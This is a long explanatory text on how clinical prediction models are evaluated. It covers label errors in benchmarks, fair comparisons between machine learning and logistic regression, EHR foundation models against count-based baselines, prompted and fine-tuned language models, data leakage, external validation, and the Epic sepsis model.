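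| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| ASE | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The model's AUROC was highest on SEP-1, although its developers had trained it on Sepsis-3. Its AUPRC was highest on Sepsis-3, partly because more patients meet that definition. The last column is lower throughout because it excludes the many patients who were easy to classify and went home from the emergency department. Since Dutta and colleagues tested only one model, their results can't show whether the ranking of models would change with the definition.

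### What happens when someone corrects the labels

The most direct test of whether label errors matter is to correct the labels and rank the models again. Few clinical studies have done this. Lin and colleagues' 2024 competition on chest X-rays came close, because it had two test sets. One had 78,946 images with text-mined labels for 40 findings. The other was a subset of 406 images, for which six people read the reports and labelled 26 findings by hand. The performance measure was mean average precision, which is similar to the AUPRC averaged over all findings.

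The top four teams on the hand-labelled images had come third, first, sixth and fifth, respectively, in the earlier contest, which used text-mined labels. But across the ten teams that entered both contests, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97.

The changes at the top are weak evidence of an effect, because the leading teams were almost tied. On the text-mined test, the top four scored between 0.277 and 0.281. When the organisers counted only the 26 findings with hand labels, the two teams that later took first and second place both scored 0.371. Their difference on the 406 images (0.526 against 0.519) could easily be due to chance. The high correlation may come mostly from the gap between strong and weak teams, so it doesn't prove that label errors are harmless. The hand labels also came from graduate students reading reports, not radiologists looking at X-rays, so any mistakes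 in the reports remained.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked labels in MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether language models can calculate medical scores from a patient's notes. GPT-4 had helped to produce the labels. In one case, it had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin value of 17.1 for albumin, but no living patient could have an albumin level that high.

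Ye and colleagues had a newer language model recalculate each answer five times without seeing the original label. They concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or had no computable answer. Doctors then worked out the answers for 50 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the new label in 37 and the original in 10. The original labels had understated the accuracy of leading language models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Ye and colleagues don't report whether the correction changed the models' order.

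Research outside medicine has produced conflicting results on whether correcting labels changes how models rank. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected the labels of a difficult image benchmark and found that the models' accuracy changed more than their order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 between the old and new rankings. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction, on a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. Researchers therefore can't assume that a ranking would stay the same under corrected labels without checking some of the labels.

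### Better labels and their cost

A team can estimate p and q by drawing, say, 200 labelled positives and 200 labelled negatives at random and having experts review the full records. It can put these estimates into the formula, and it can also check the formula's assumption by comparing the scores of correctly labelled cases with those of missed cases. In the eight-patient example, model B ranks the infected patients with a positive label first and second, and the missed ones fourth and sixth.

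Reviewing the 400 records takes 200 hours of expert time if three reviewers each spend ten minutes on every record. The result is still imprecise. If the reviewers found 10 errors among the 200 labelled negatives, the estimate of q would be 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.91 to 0.97.

Reviewing only the cases where a model disagrees with the label saves time but favours that model. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* tested a model that looks for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Three epidemiologists reviewed all 44 images on which the model and the label disagreed, and sided with the model on nine. They also reviewed 20 images that both the model and the label had classed as free of parasites, and disagreed with both on five. A review limited to disagreements would have raised the model's accuracy and missed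 the five errors it shared with the labels. When several models are compared, reviewing a random sample of cases avoids this bias.

Using several reviewers makes it possible to measure their agreement. Raw agreement can mislead when the outcome is rare. If two reviewers each call 5% of patients positive at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

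If the two reviewers agree on 95% of the patients, kappa is only (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.47. The three epidemiologists all agreed on 69 of 84 images, and their kappa was 0.72.

The number of experts needed grows quickly. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 specialist radiologists from four countries checked labels that a language model had extracted from reports, and each imaging study received three independent reviews. The radiologists saw the suggested labels as they worked, which saves time but may have made them more likely to agree with those labels. The doctors in the study by Ye and colleagues mostly worked without seeing either label, but each case had only one reviewer.

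Strict review can also leave very few patients. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), radiologists labelled X-rays from an outside collection. Two readers agreed on 30 positive cases, and adjudication then settled another 49. The organisers left out the remaining candidates, so the test set had only 79 cases and may contain fewer ambiguous images than a radiologist sees in practice.

Scoring the models under several definitions needs no expert review. Most of the work is writing code for each definition and, if the aim is to compare methods, retraining the models. All definitions should use the same patients where possible, since the choice of patients accounted for most of the differences in the sepsis study. If the models' ranking changes, a hospital has to decide which definition best matches the patients it wants to find.

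### Experts also disagree

Expert review may replace one doubtful label with another. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues argue that specialists often disagree to a degree that would be unacceptable in other sciences. For example, in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from each of two public collections, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in both. They also often disagreed with each other. In 40 of 47 such cases, one accepted the disease label, while the other saw no disease or couldn't make it out.

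Some disagreement comes from a vague question. Ye and colleagues found patient notes that covered several weeks, with no indication of which day the doctor should score. In other cases the official rules had changed. Older American guidance multiplies a high dose of methadone by 12 to get the equivalent dose of morphine, while current guidance multiplies it by 4.7. Stating the date and the rule would remove this kind of disagreement without more reviewers.

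When experts disagree even though the question is clear, a majority vote hides the uncertainty. Cabitza and colleagues recommend using several reviewers and representing their uncertainty, for example by recording that two of three saw pneumonia. A team comparing models can also score them against each reviewer separately. If the same model scores best against every reviewer, the disagreement hardly matters for choosing between the models, but if the best model changes with the reviewer, the labels can't support a firm ranking.

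Later evidence, such as a biopsy or post-mortem examination, can sometimes settle cases that the reviewers could not. But only some patients have these tests, usually because a doctor suspected a problem, so a test set built from these patients again depends on who gets tested.

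## Choosing the models and giving each a fair chance

A comparison can be unfair even when both models use the same patients, prediction time and labels. Researchers may give one model extra inputs or weeks of tuning and run the other once on its default settings. In many papers the researchers invented one of the models themselves, so they know how to get good results from it and have a reason to want it to do better.

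Four rules cover most of what can go wrong, and breaking them usually leaves signs in the paper:

| Rule | Signs that a paper breaks it |
|---|---|
| Same inputs | The lists of variables differ, or only one model gets clinical notes or scans |
| Same training patients | Sample sizes differ between models, or one model comes pretrained on other patients |
| Comparable tuning | The paper describes a search for good settings for the new model only |
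| Strong baseline | The only rival is an old clinical score, or a regression with a handful of variables |

The same table of inputs can suit some models better than others. In *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, John, Kim and colleagues (2024) predicted dementia, bipolar disorder and lung cancer with logistic regression, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. Every model received the patient's age, sex and a comorbidity score, plus a yes or no for each diagnosis and drug in the previous year. Regression and boosted trees generally ranked patients better than the neural networks did. But this table leaves out the order and dates of events, which some networks can use. The result therefore applies only to networks that work from such a table.

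A team can unintentionally train its models on different patients. Some regression software drops every patient with a missing value, while most boosted-tree software keeps them. If the team runs both on default settings, the regression is trained on fewer and probably sicker patients.

Comparable tuning is hard to define. If each model gets the same number of attempts, a large network uses far more computing time than a regression, but if each gets the same computing time, the regression may get thousands of attempts and the network three. Either choice is acceptable, but researchers should report how many settings they tried for each model and how they chose the final one. For example, suppose two methods are equally good and each score on the test patients varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. A team that runs the rival method once and reports the best of 20 runs of its own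 will, on average, report a lead of about 0.019. Choosing the run by its score on separate patients would remove that average lead.

A strong baseline takes some work too. Very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, but a regression with a single weight for temperature can only make the risk rise or fall steadily. Adding a squared term or splitting temperature into ranges takes little time and lets the regression predict high risk at both extremes. If the regression lacks such terms, boosted trees may perform better only for that reason.

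### Machine learning against logistic regression

The best-known evidence on how much fairness matters comes from Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*. They found 71 studies from January 2016 to August 2017 that tested logistic regression against machine learning on clinical data. They checked each comparison for five signs of bias:

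- The paper tested the models in a biased way or did not explain how it tested them.
- Only one side had its variables selected by an automatic procedure beforehand.
- The two sides treated continuous variables differently, for example exact age for one and age groups for the other.
- The two sides had different predictors.
- Only one side had a correction for a rare outcome, such as removing patients without it from the training data.

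A comparison counted as low risk only if all five were clearly absent. Of the 282 comparisons that reported an AUROC for both models, 145 were low risk.

Christodoulou and colleagues measured the gap between machine learning and regression on the logit scale, ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)), which stretches differences between scores close to 1. In comparisons at low risk of bias, the average gap was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.18). In those at high risk, machine learning led by 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47). If the regression had an AUROC of 0.75, a lead of 0.34 would put the machine-learning model at about 0.81. The interval from the low-risk comparisons would put it between about 0.71 and 0.78, so either method could still have a modest advantage.

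This doesn't prove that unfair treatment caused the whole lead, because the high-risk studies may have differed in other ways, and a paper that explained its methods badly also counted as high risk. Still, 48 of the 71 studies had unclear or potentially biased testing for at least one model, often because researchers had tuned the model or selected its variables on all the data, including the test patients. That tends to help flexible models more, since they can fit more of the chance patterns in those patients.

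The five signs also do not cover some kinds of unequal treatment. Only seven studies clearly checked whether the regression needed curved effects, and 63 did not mention combinations of variables. Many of the regressions were therefore probably weaker than they could have been, yet they performed as well as the machine-learning models in the fair comparisons. The machine-learning models may have been weak as well, because for the most common methods at least half of the studies did not make clear how they chose the settings.

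The review is also a poor guide to modern health records. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors, and 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used a single hidden layer. All 23 comparisons with more than 100 predictors were at high risk of bias (their median gap in AUROC was −0.005, slightly in favour of regression). The review therefore has no fair test on tables with very many predictors, the kind on which Pollet and McDermott's boosted trees later came first. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (2025), a viewpoint article, argues that no method is best for all clinical tables and that the best one is likely to depend on factors such as the sample size, the number of predictors and how rare the outcome is.

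A larger audit suggests that the problems continued after 2017. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) examined 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019 with PROBAST, a standard checklist covering patients, predictors, outcomes and analysis, and rated 148 of 171 analyses (87%) at high risk of bias. Of the 152 models developed, 85 had too few patients with the outcome, usually fewer than ten per candidate predictor. By that standard, a study with 50 deaths should consider no more than five predictors. Researchers handled missing data badly for 62 models and did not properly check 59 for overfitting, which means learning chance patterns that don't recur in new patients.

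*Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for cancer research, with 84% of models at high risk of bias. Neither audit set out to compare machine-learning papers with regression papers, so neither shows that machine-learning papers are worse. Andaur Navarro and colleagues also rated only one model per study, the one its developers recommended or, if there was none, the most accurate. Their 87% is a good reason to distrust a published AUROC, but it doesn't measure how often a comparison was unfair to the competing model.

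### When one side gets better predictors

*Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* (Didier, Nigro and colleagues, 2024) applied the same five checks to 12 studies that predicted survival in lung cancer. In the three studies that gave machine learning and regression different predictors, machine learning outperformed regression by 0.05, 0.09 and 0.11. In the other nine, the gap ranged from −0.09 to 0.23, with a median of 0.035. This pattern is consistent with better predictors explaining part of the lead, though 12 studies are too few to be sure.

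The review pooled only the six studies that reported confidence intervals, including all three with unequal predictors. It also used the best model on each side, which favours the side with more attempts. Even without these problems, the pooled result would be hard to use because the abstract and results section disagree. The abstract reports 0.78 for machine learning and 0.70 for regression and describes machine learning as superior, while the results section reports 0.70 and 0.62 and no statistically significant difference.

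One study of 28,873 patients with lung cancer passed all five checks but still looks suspicious. Its random forest scored 0.771, while its regression scored 0.537, barely better than guessing. Stage and other well-known factors strongly predict survival in lung cancer, so a well-built regression on that many patients should score much higher. A reader who sees such a low baseline should find out which variables the regression used before believing that the random forest is better.

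Unequal inputs also occur in new work on large language models. In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a transplanted kidney would fail within 360 days. They report that language models outperformed the boosted trees that a German transplant centre is evaluating in a clinical study, with the best language models scoring 0.90 and the trees 0.89. But the language models had the doctors' notes as well as the measurements, while the trees had only tabular data. With the measurements alone, the language models scored between 0.86 and 0.88.

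A hospital might still prefer the language model, since the hospital already has the notes and the trees can't use them as they are. But the result isn't evidence that language models learn more from the same data. A fairer test would also give the trees information from the notes, such as counts of important words.

Ravichandran and colleagues came closer to this when they predicted death in intensive care on 3,236 test stays from MIMIC-III. They compared language models with a combination of two older networks, one for notes and one for measurements. With both kinds of input, the combined networks scored 0.90 and the language models scored between 0.91 and 0.93. The language models' small lead can't come from extra inputs, but it may partly reflect the age of the networks they were compared with.

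### Pretrained models against simple counts

Three benchmarks from 2025 compared EHR foundation models with simple methods on the same patients and labels. The simple methods mostly count how often each code appears in a patient's record and pass the counts to boosted trees or logistic regression.

The largest is *FoMoH*, by Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), which uses the records of about 5.3 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. Its 14 tasks are to predict death in hospital, a long stay, readmission, and 11 acute or chronic conditions. Pang and colleagues pretrained six foundation models from scratch on the same 60% of patients and gave them all about 120 million parameters, so neither size nor extra patients can explain the differences between them. They then froze each network and trained a logistic regression on its output. The table shows each model's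 average rank by AUROC over the 14 tasks, where 1 is best. "Llama" uses the design of the language model of that name but was trained on medical codes.

| Model | Average rank, up to 100,000 labelled records | Average rank, 100 labelled records |
|---|---|---|
| CEHR-GPT | 2.07 | 2.50 |
| MOTOR | 2.57 | 3.21 |
| Best simple baseline | 3.43 | 4.64 |
| Mamba | 3.79 | 5.14 |
| CEHR-BERT | 4.86 | 3.71 |
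| CORE-BEHRT | 4.86 | 4.29 |
| Llama | 6.79 | 6.43 |
| Mamba, pretrained at Stanford | 7.64 | 6.07 |

Only two foundation models beat the best simple baseline on average when labels were plentiful, but four did with 100 labels. These averages don't show the large differences between tasks. MOTOR was the best model for readmission and one of the worst for a rare leukaemia. Ranks also don't show the size of a lead, and the baseline row has a small advantage if Pang and colleagues chose the best simple model separately for each task.

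Even this careful design did not give every model the same inputs, because each kept the types of data its developers had chosen. CEHR-GPT ranked first although it used no laboratory tests, and Llama, which did use them, ranked near the bottom. Pang and colleagues think that how a model represents time matters more than the types of data it uses. CEHR-GPT and MOTOR both learn during pretraining how long it takes until an event occurs.

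Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, used eight of the EHRSHOT tasks with the official training and test split. They grouped diagnoses and drugs into 388 categories and counted each category separately for the past year and for all earlier years. They gave the resulting 776 counts to boosted trees or to TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. They compared these models with CLMBR, the Stanford foundation model released with EHRSHOT, and with a two-step method in which one language model summarises the record and a smaller one classifies the summary.

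When each patient counted once, with the earliest label, the count models had the best AUROC on five tasks, the two-step method on three and CLMBR on none. With the latest label, the count models were best on four tasks, the two-step method on two and CLMBR on one, leaving out readmission because it had become too rare. The count models used only diagnoses and drugs, while CLMBR could also use other kinds of codes. But Gao and colleagues show only the best variant of each method, and the two-step method had more variants to choose from. Several of the diagnoses are also rare, so chance could change which method scores best.

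The third benchmark, *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), covers two tasks from MIMIC-IV and two from EHRSHOT. It adds a group of neural networks that take hourly grids of measurements. These are the AUROCs after training on all the labelled data:

| Task | Best network on hourly grid | Boosted trees on counts | CLMBR |
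|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.857 |
| 25 conditions in intensive care | 0.700 | 0.848 | 0.782 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.691 |
| Pancreatic cancer within a year | 0.636 | 0.781 | 0.706 |

The hourly grids may look like the worst choice because they held less information. They left out variables that were missing more than 90% of the time, and on EHRSHOT they covered only the last seven days before discharge, so they could not include a diagnosis from the previous year, which might matter a great deal for pancreatic cancer. The benchmark's explanation is that nobody had optimised the choice of variables for these networks.

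On readmission, CLMBR scored 0.736 after training on 16 examples but only 0.691 after training on all of them. More data should not make a model this much worse, so the final classifier may have been poorly trained or tuned, or the 16 examples may have been a lucky sample. At 0.736, CLMBR would have beaten the counts by 0.05 instead of 0.006.

Models based on code counts were competitive in all three benchmarks, so a paper without such a baseline has not shown much. Some of the results also suggest that pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. In the cross-representation benchmark, CLMBR beat the counts on three of the four tasks when trained on 16 examples, which is consistent with the results with 100 labels at Columbia.

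The three benchmarks differ on whether foundation models win when labels are plentiful. At Columbia, the best two won on average, while CLMBR lost on most of the tasks that Gao and colleagues chose and won two and lost two in the third benchmark. Pretraining on local patients can't fully explain the difference, because CLMBR was also pretrained on local patients in the case of EHRSHOT, which comes from Stanford. The choice of foundation model probably matters more. At Columbia, pretraining would have seemed useless to someone who tested only Llama and useful to someone who tested only MOTOR.

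### Does training only the last layer hold foundation models back?

The foundation models in these benchmarks were also at a disadvantage because Pang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both kept the pretrained network frozen and trained only a classifier on top. This takes little compute and shows how useful the pretraining was by itself, but it prevented the foundation models from adapting completely to each task, which the boosted trees could do.

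Gupta and colleagues tested CLMBR-T both ways on four MIMIC-IV tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over three training runs. It also includes the language model Mistral-7B with a prompt alone and after training on MIMIC-IV (their method, tEHR).

| Model | Death, intensive care | Readmission, intensive care | Death, hospital | Readmission, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on code counts | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
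| CLMBR-T, frozen | 0.793 | 0.724 | 0.881 | 0.708 |
| CLMBR-T, fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.762 | 0.915 | 0.762 |
| Mistral-7B, prompt only | 0.559 | 0.539 | 0.627 | 0.528 |
| Mistral-7B, trained (tEHR) | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |

With its weights frozen, CLMBR-T did better than the trees on two tasks and worse on two. Fine-tuning the whole network raised its AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, and it then did better on all four.

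Fine-tuning may matter less for the models that Pang and colleagues pretrained on local patients than for CLMBR-T, which came from another hospital and so had more to adapt to. But they warn that fine-tuning could change their conclusions, particularly for models like CEHR-BERT, which are trained to fill in hidden codes, not to predict distant events. A comparison with frozen networks can show which pretraining gives the most useful starting point, but not that trees are better than a foundation model at its best.

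The trees in this test were also at a disadvantage. They used only code counts, while the trained Mistral model had laboratory test values. Gupta and colleagues also cut each history to the most recent events that would fit into both the language model and the code-based networks, and gave most models this shortened version. This makes the inputs more equal, but trees have no length limit, so a hospital would give them the full history.

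### Turning a record into text

Researchers can write a patient's record as text in many ways. Gupta and colleagues describe one event after another. Ravichandran and colleagues list each measurement's name and successive values, then add the doctor's note.

Text takes up much more space than codes. In *GLoC-EHR*, Shin and Kim (2026) found that the first 24 hours of a hospital stay averaged 4,700 tokens (words or parts of words) and a whole stay averaged 12,800, with one stay in ten exceeding 48,000. Gupta and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens. If a record is too long, researchers have to choose what to cut, and in a long stay the reason for admission may be cut first. A paper should therefore report how many records were shortened and which part was kept.

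When Gupta and colleagues gave the same Mistral network newly created symbols for the medical codes instead of descriptions, its AUROC for death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772. Shuffling the descriptions so that each event had another event's name also made predictions much worse. The model therefore uses what it learned about medicine from ordinary text. Removing the numerical values also made predictions worse, but removing the time between events made little difference.

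### Prompting a language model or training it

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without training them, on records from Vanderbilt University's medical centre and from MIMIC-IV. GPT-3.5 scored 0.537 at Vanderbilt and 0.517 on MIMIC-IV, close to guessing. GPT-4 scored 0.629 and 0.602, and boosted trees trained on local patients scored 0.847 and 0.894. Adding labelled examples to the prompt did not close the gap.

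These results are dated, since GPT-4 came out in 2023 and OpenAI had already released newer models when the study appeared in May 2025. The trees also had an advantage that has little to do with the quality of the method, because they were trained on thousands of local outcomes while GPT-4 was given a few examples at most. The comparison is reasonable for a hospital that has its own data and can train trees, but a clinic without such data needs to know how a prompted model compares with a ready-made score like NEWS.

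Training a language model on local records removes most of this disadvantage. In the table above, the trained Mistral model has the highest AUROC on all four tasks, leading the fine-tuned CLMBR-T by between 0.013 and 0.032. The prompted Mistral model is barely above chance on three of the tasks.

Shin and Kim got a similar result with a different design, in which a separate network compresses the coded record and a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, makes the prediction from the compressed version. They tested it on three MIMIC-IV tasks, with five training runs for each trained model. For these tests, they fine-tuned EHR-BERT, their own pretrained network for coded records.

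| Model | Death in hospital | Long stay | Readmission | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on code counts | 0.953 | 0.862 | 0.776 | 0.864 |
| EHR-BERT | 0.961 | 0.870 | 0.782 | 0.871 |
| GLoC-EHR | 0.956 | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.879 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt only | 0.827 | 0.639 | 0.527 | 0.664 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt, reasoning first | 0.678 | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.567 |

GLoC-EHR's average lead over the trees is about 0.015, and most of it comes from readmission. On death in hospital, the trees almost match GLoC-EHR, and EHR-BERT is ahead of both. (A version of GLoC-EHR trained on all three tasks at once beats the trees on AUROC but not on AUPRC.) GLoC-EHR was also trained to write the hospital-course section of discharge summaries, which gave it information from clinical text that the trees did not get, even though all the models used only coded records when making their predictions.

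The prompted Llama model predicted death fairly well but readmission no better than chance. Asking it to reason first made every score worse, possibly because a model that has reasoned to a "yes" then gives it a probability near 100%, leaving little difference between patients to rank them by. Shin and Kim saw this in an early version of their model. After learning to write explanations, it gave almost all patients a probability below 2% or above 98%, and its average AUROC was only 0.658. Further training with rewards for correct answers raised the average to 0.866.

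A prompted model can look better or worse depending on how researchers score it. The cross-representation benchmark took yes-or-no answers from four language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters and scored them only by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are right. GPT-OSS-20B had the best F1 for death in intensive care, at 0.254, against 0.251 for the best of the other models. But the benchmark applied a fixed cut-off of 50% to those other models, which is usually a poor choice for a rare outcome. A better cut-off for each could easily change the order.

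A newer general-purpose model did much better with a prompt alone. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) cut the clinical notes from each of 702 MIMIC-III admissions at a random moment and had another language model write questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. The same model then took the answers from the later notes. On 500 test questions, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.699 with a prompt alone and 0.799 after training on the other 6,400 questions. GPT-5 scored 0.795 without this training.

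Turtel and colleagues, who work for a company that sells the training software, report that their model slightly outperformed GPT-5. A lead of 0.004 on 500 questions from about 50 admissions is too small to separate the two. More interestingly, GPT-5 matched a model with local training, whereas GPT-4 fell far short of one in the Vanderbilt study. But the two studies differ too much to measure the progress between them, because one used notes and the other mainly coded records, and the newer study's questions cover many kinds of events. The newer study also did not test boosted trees or regression, so we cannot tell whether a simple model would beat 0.80 on these questions.

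### Earlier exposure to the test patients

Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text and rarely publish a full list of it. Researchers need approval and a signed agreement to use MIMIC, so its records should not be on the open web, but excerpts or whole copies may have ended up there anyway. If a language model was trained on a test patient's discharge summary, it may partly reproduce the outcome from memorized text instead of predicting it. Boosted trees trained from scratch can't have this advantage.

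The same problem exists for EHR foundation models, but it is easier to prevent because researchers control the pretraining. Pang and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and Shin and Kim all kept the test patients out of every training stage they ran themselves. Turtel and colleagues also kept patients separate. These precautions cannot undo what Mistral, gpt-oss-120b or GPT-5 learned before the researchers started working with them.

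The Vanderbilt study allows a rough check for memorization of MIMIC patients, since one of its two datasets is private. If GPT-4 had memorized them, it should have come closer to the trees on MIMIC-IV than on Vanderbilt's records, but the gap was larger on MIMIC-IV (0.29 compared with 0.22). This is weak evidence against memorization by GPT-4, though the tasks may have differed in difficulty between the two hospitals, and it doesn't extend to later models with other training data.

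Researchers can check more directly whether a language model has seen the test records by giving it the first lines of one and comparing its continuation with the real text. A match would be strong evidence of memorisation, but the lack of one would not rule it out. A safer approach is to test on private records of patients who entered hospital after the model's training data ends. Researchers should also train and test the tree models within this private dataset, because otherwise a drop in the language model's score could mean that the new patients are harder to predict.

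### Language models go out of date before the papers do

Privacy rules also affect which language models researchers test. Shin and Kim ran all of theirs on their own servers to keep patient data from leaving, which limited them to models that anyone can download. Turtel and colleagues used outside providers only after confirming that the providers met the terms for MIMIC data. Many teams instead test small or older models, which is simpler. The Mistral and Llama models that did so badly when prompted in the two papers from late 2026 both date from 2024.

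GPT-5 is the newest general-purpose model in any of these studies, and it already has successors. The low scores of prompted Mistral and Llama are therefore no evidence that a current frontier model would do badly, and GPT-5's result is no evidence that a current model would beat boosted trees. To find out how they compare, a study would have to give a current model and well-tuned trees the same information about the same patients, preferably from a hospital whose records have never been public.

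Such a test would soon be out of date as well, but it can be repeated quickly. If the team keeps the test patients, the exact prompt, the rules for shortening records and the scoring code, it can run each new model on the same questions. It should also record the test date and the exact version of every model, because a company can change the model behind a product name without changing the name. The trees don't need retraining, and comparing their score with each new language model's shows how much of any improvement a simple method could already have achieved.

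## Splitting the data and testing at other hospitals

After giving its models the same inputs and equal tuning, a team must still choose which patients to hold out for testing, and that choice determines what the test score estimates.

| Held back for the test | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Random stays | Performance on more stays by largely the same patients |
| Whole patients | Performance on new patients at the same hospital in the same years |
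| Later years | Performance at the same hospital after its patients and care have changed |
| Whole hospitals | Performance at a hospital that provided no training data |

Testing a finished model on later years or other hospitals is called external validation. A test can use data from several hospitals without being external. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) predicts antibiotic resistance with models trained on four hospitals' records and tested on other patients from the same four, and it states that this is not external validation. When trained only on Stanford patients, its models performed unevenly at the other three hospitals.

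*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) trains models on five intensive care databases and tests them on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six has been the test set. It then trains on all six and tests on three others.

### One patient with two stays

Suppose a man with a rare muscle disease enters hospital in January and again in March, and dies in June. The task is to predict death within a year of admission, so both stays have the label 1. The team randomly assigns 80% of stays to the training data. If his March stay is in the test data, his January stay has an 80% chance of being in the training data, with the same diagnosis, the same unusual drugs and similar kidney results.

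A flexible model can learn from the January stay that this combination ends in death. It then gives the March stay a high risk, which is scored as a success. The model would not have this advantage with a new patient who had the same disease. Splitting by stay can also change which model scores higher, because a neural network with thousands of inputs can recognize one man, while a regression with ten inputs hardly can.

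Keeping all of a patient's stays on the same side of the split prevents the model from being tested on patients it was trained on. Splitting by year does not, because a patient can have one stay before the cut-off and another after it. A hospital testing a product for its own use may want to keep these patients in the test, since patients do return in practice, as long as the model learned only from outcomes already known at the cut-off. A team comparing methods should remove these patients or report the results for them separately.

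### Other ways information leaks into a test

Preparing the data before splitting it is a form of data leakage, as is splitting by stay. A team might have 200 patients and 5,000 inputs that are unrelated to death. If it picks the 20 inputs that differ most between the patients who died and those who survived, and only then sets aside 50 patients for testing, the choice of inputs already reflects chance differences among those 50. The model will therefore seem to predict death. Copying patients with a rare outcome to balance the data before the split is just as harmful, because copies of one patient can end up in both the training and test sets. Filling in missing values with an average over all patients usually does less harm, because no single patient changes the average much. The safe order is to split first and base every later step on the training patients alone.

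Testing repeatedly on the same patients also leaks information, as in the earlier example of a team that reports the best of 20 runs. This can happen across a whole field if many teams use the same public test set and publish only the versions that score well on it.

Some inputs reveal the outcome, such as a discharge diagnosis, which doesn't exist yet when a model makes its prediction on the first day. Even data recorded before the prediction can be too close to the outcome. If a patient dies at hour 25, the entries for hour 24 may describe the attempt to resuscitate her. *BEDS-Bench* (Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021) therefore used the first 24 hours of data but excluded admissions shorter than 30 hours, which leaves a gap of at least six hours.

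A blood culture order is harder to judge. The model would have this information when it makes its prediction, so using it doesn't break any rule about timing. But a doctor who orders the culture already suspects an infection, so an alert an hour later gives her little new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) call this label leakage in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They studied it in one of the most widely used prediction models in American hospitals.

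### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and Epic developed it on records from three health organisations. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotics.

Epic's fact sheet for its sepsis prediction model gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552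 patients with sepsis (67%). About 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich also quotes the company as saying that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. The number is correct, but the model flagged about 38 hospital stays for every such patient it found. The threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold.

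The definition of sepsis better explains the gap between 0.63 and the fact sheet's figure. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis. But he objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Kamran and colleagues then examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers scored the model at three cut-off points and also built a simple regression that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders.

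| Predictions counted | Epic model | Regression without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Entire stay | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

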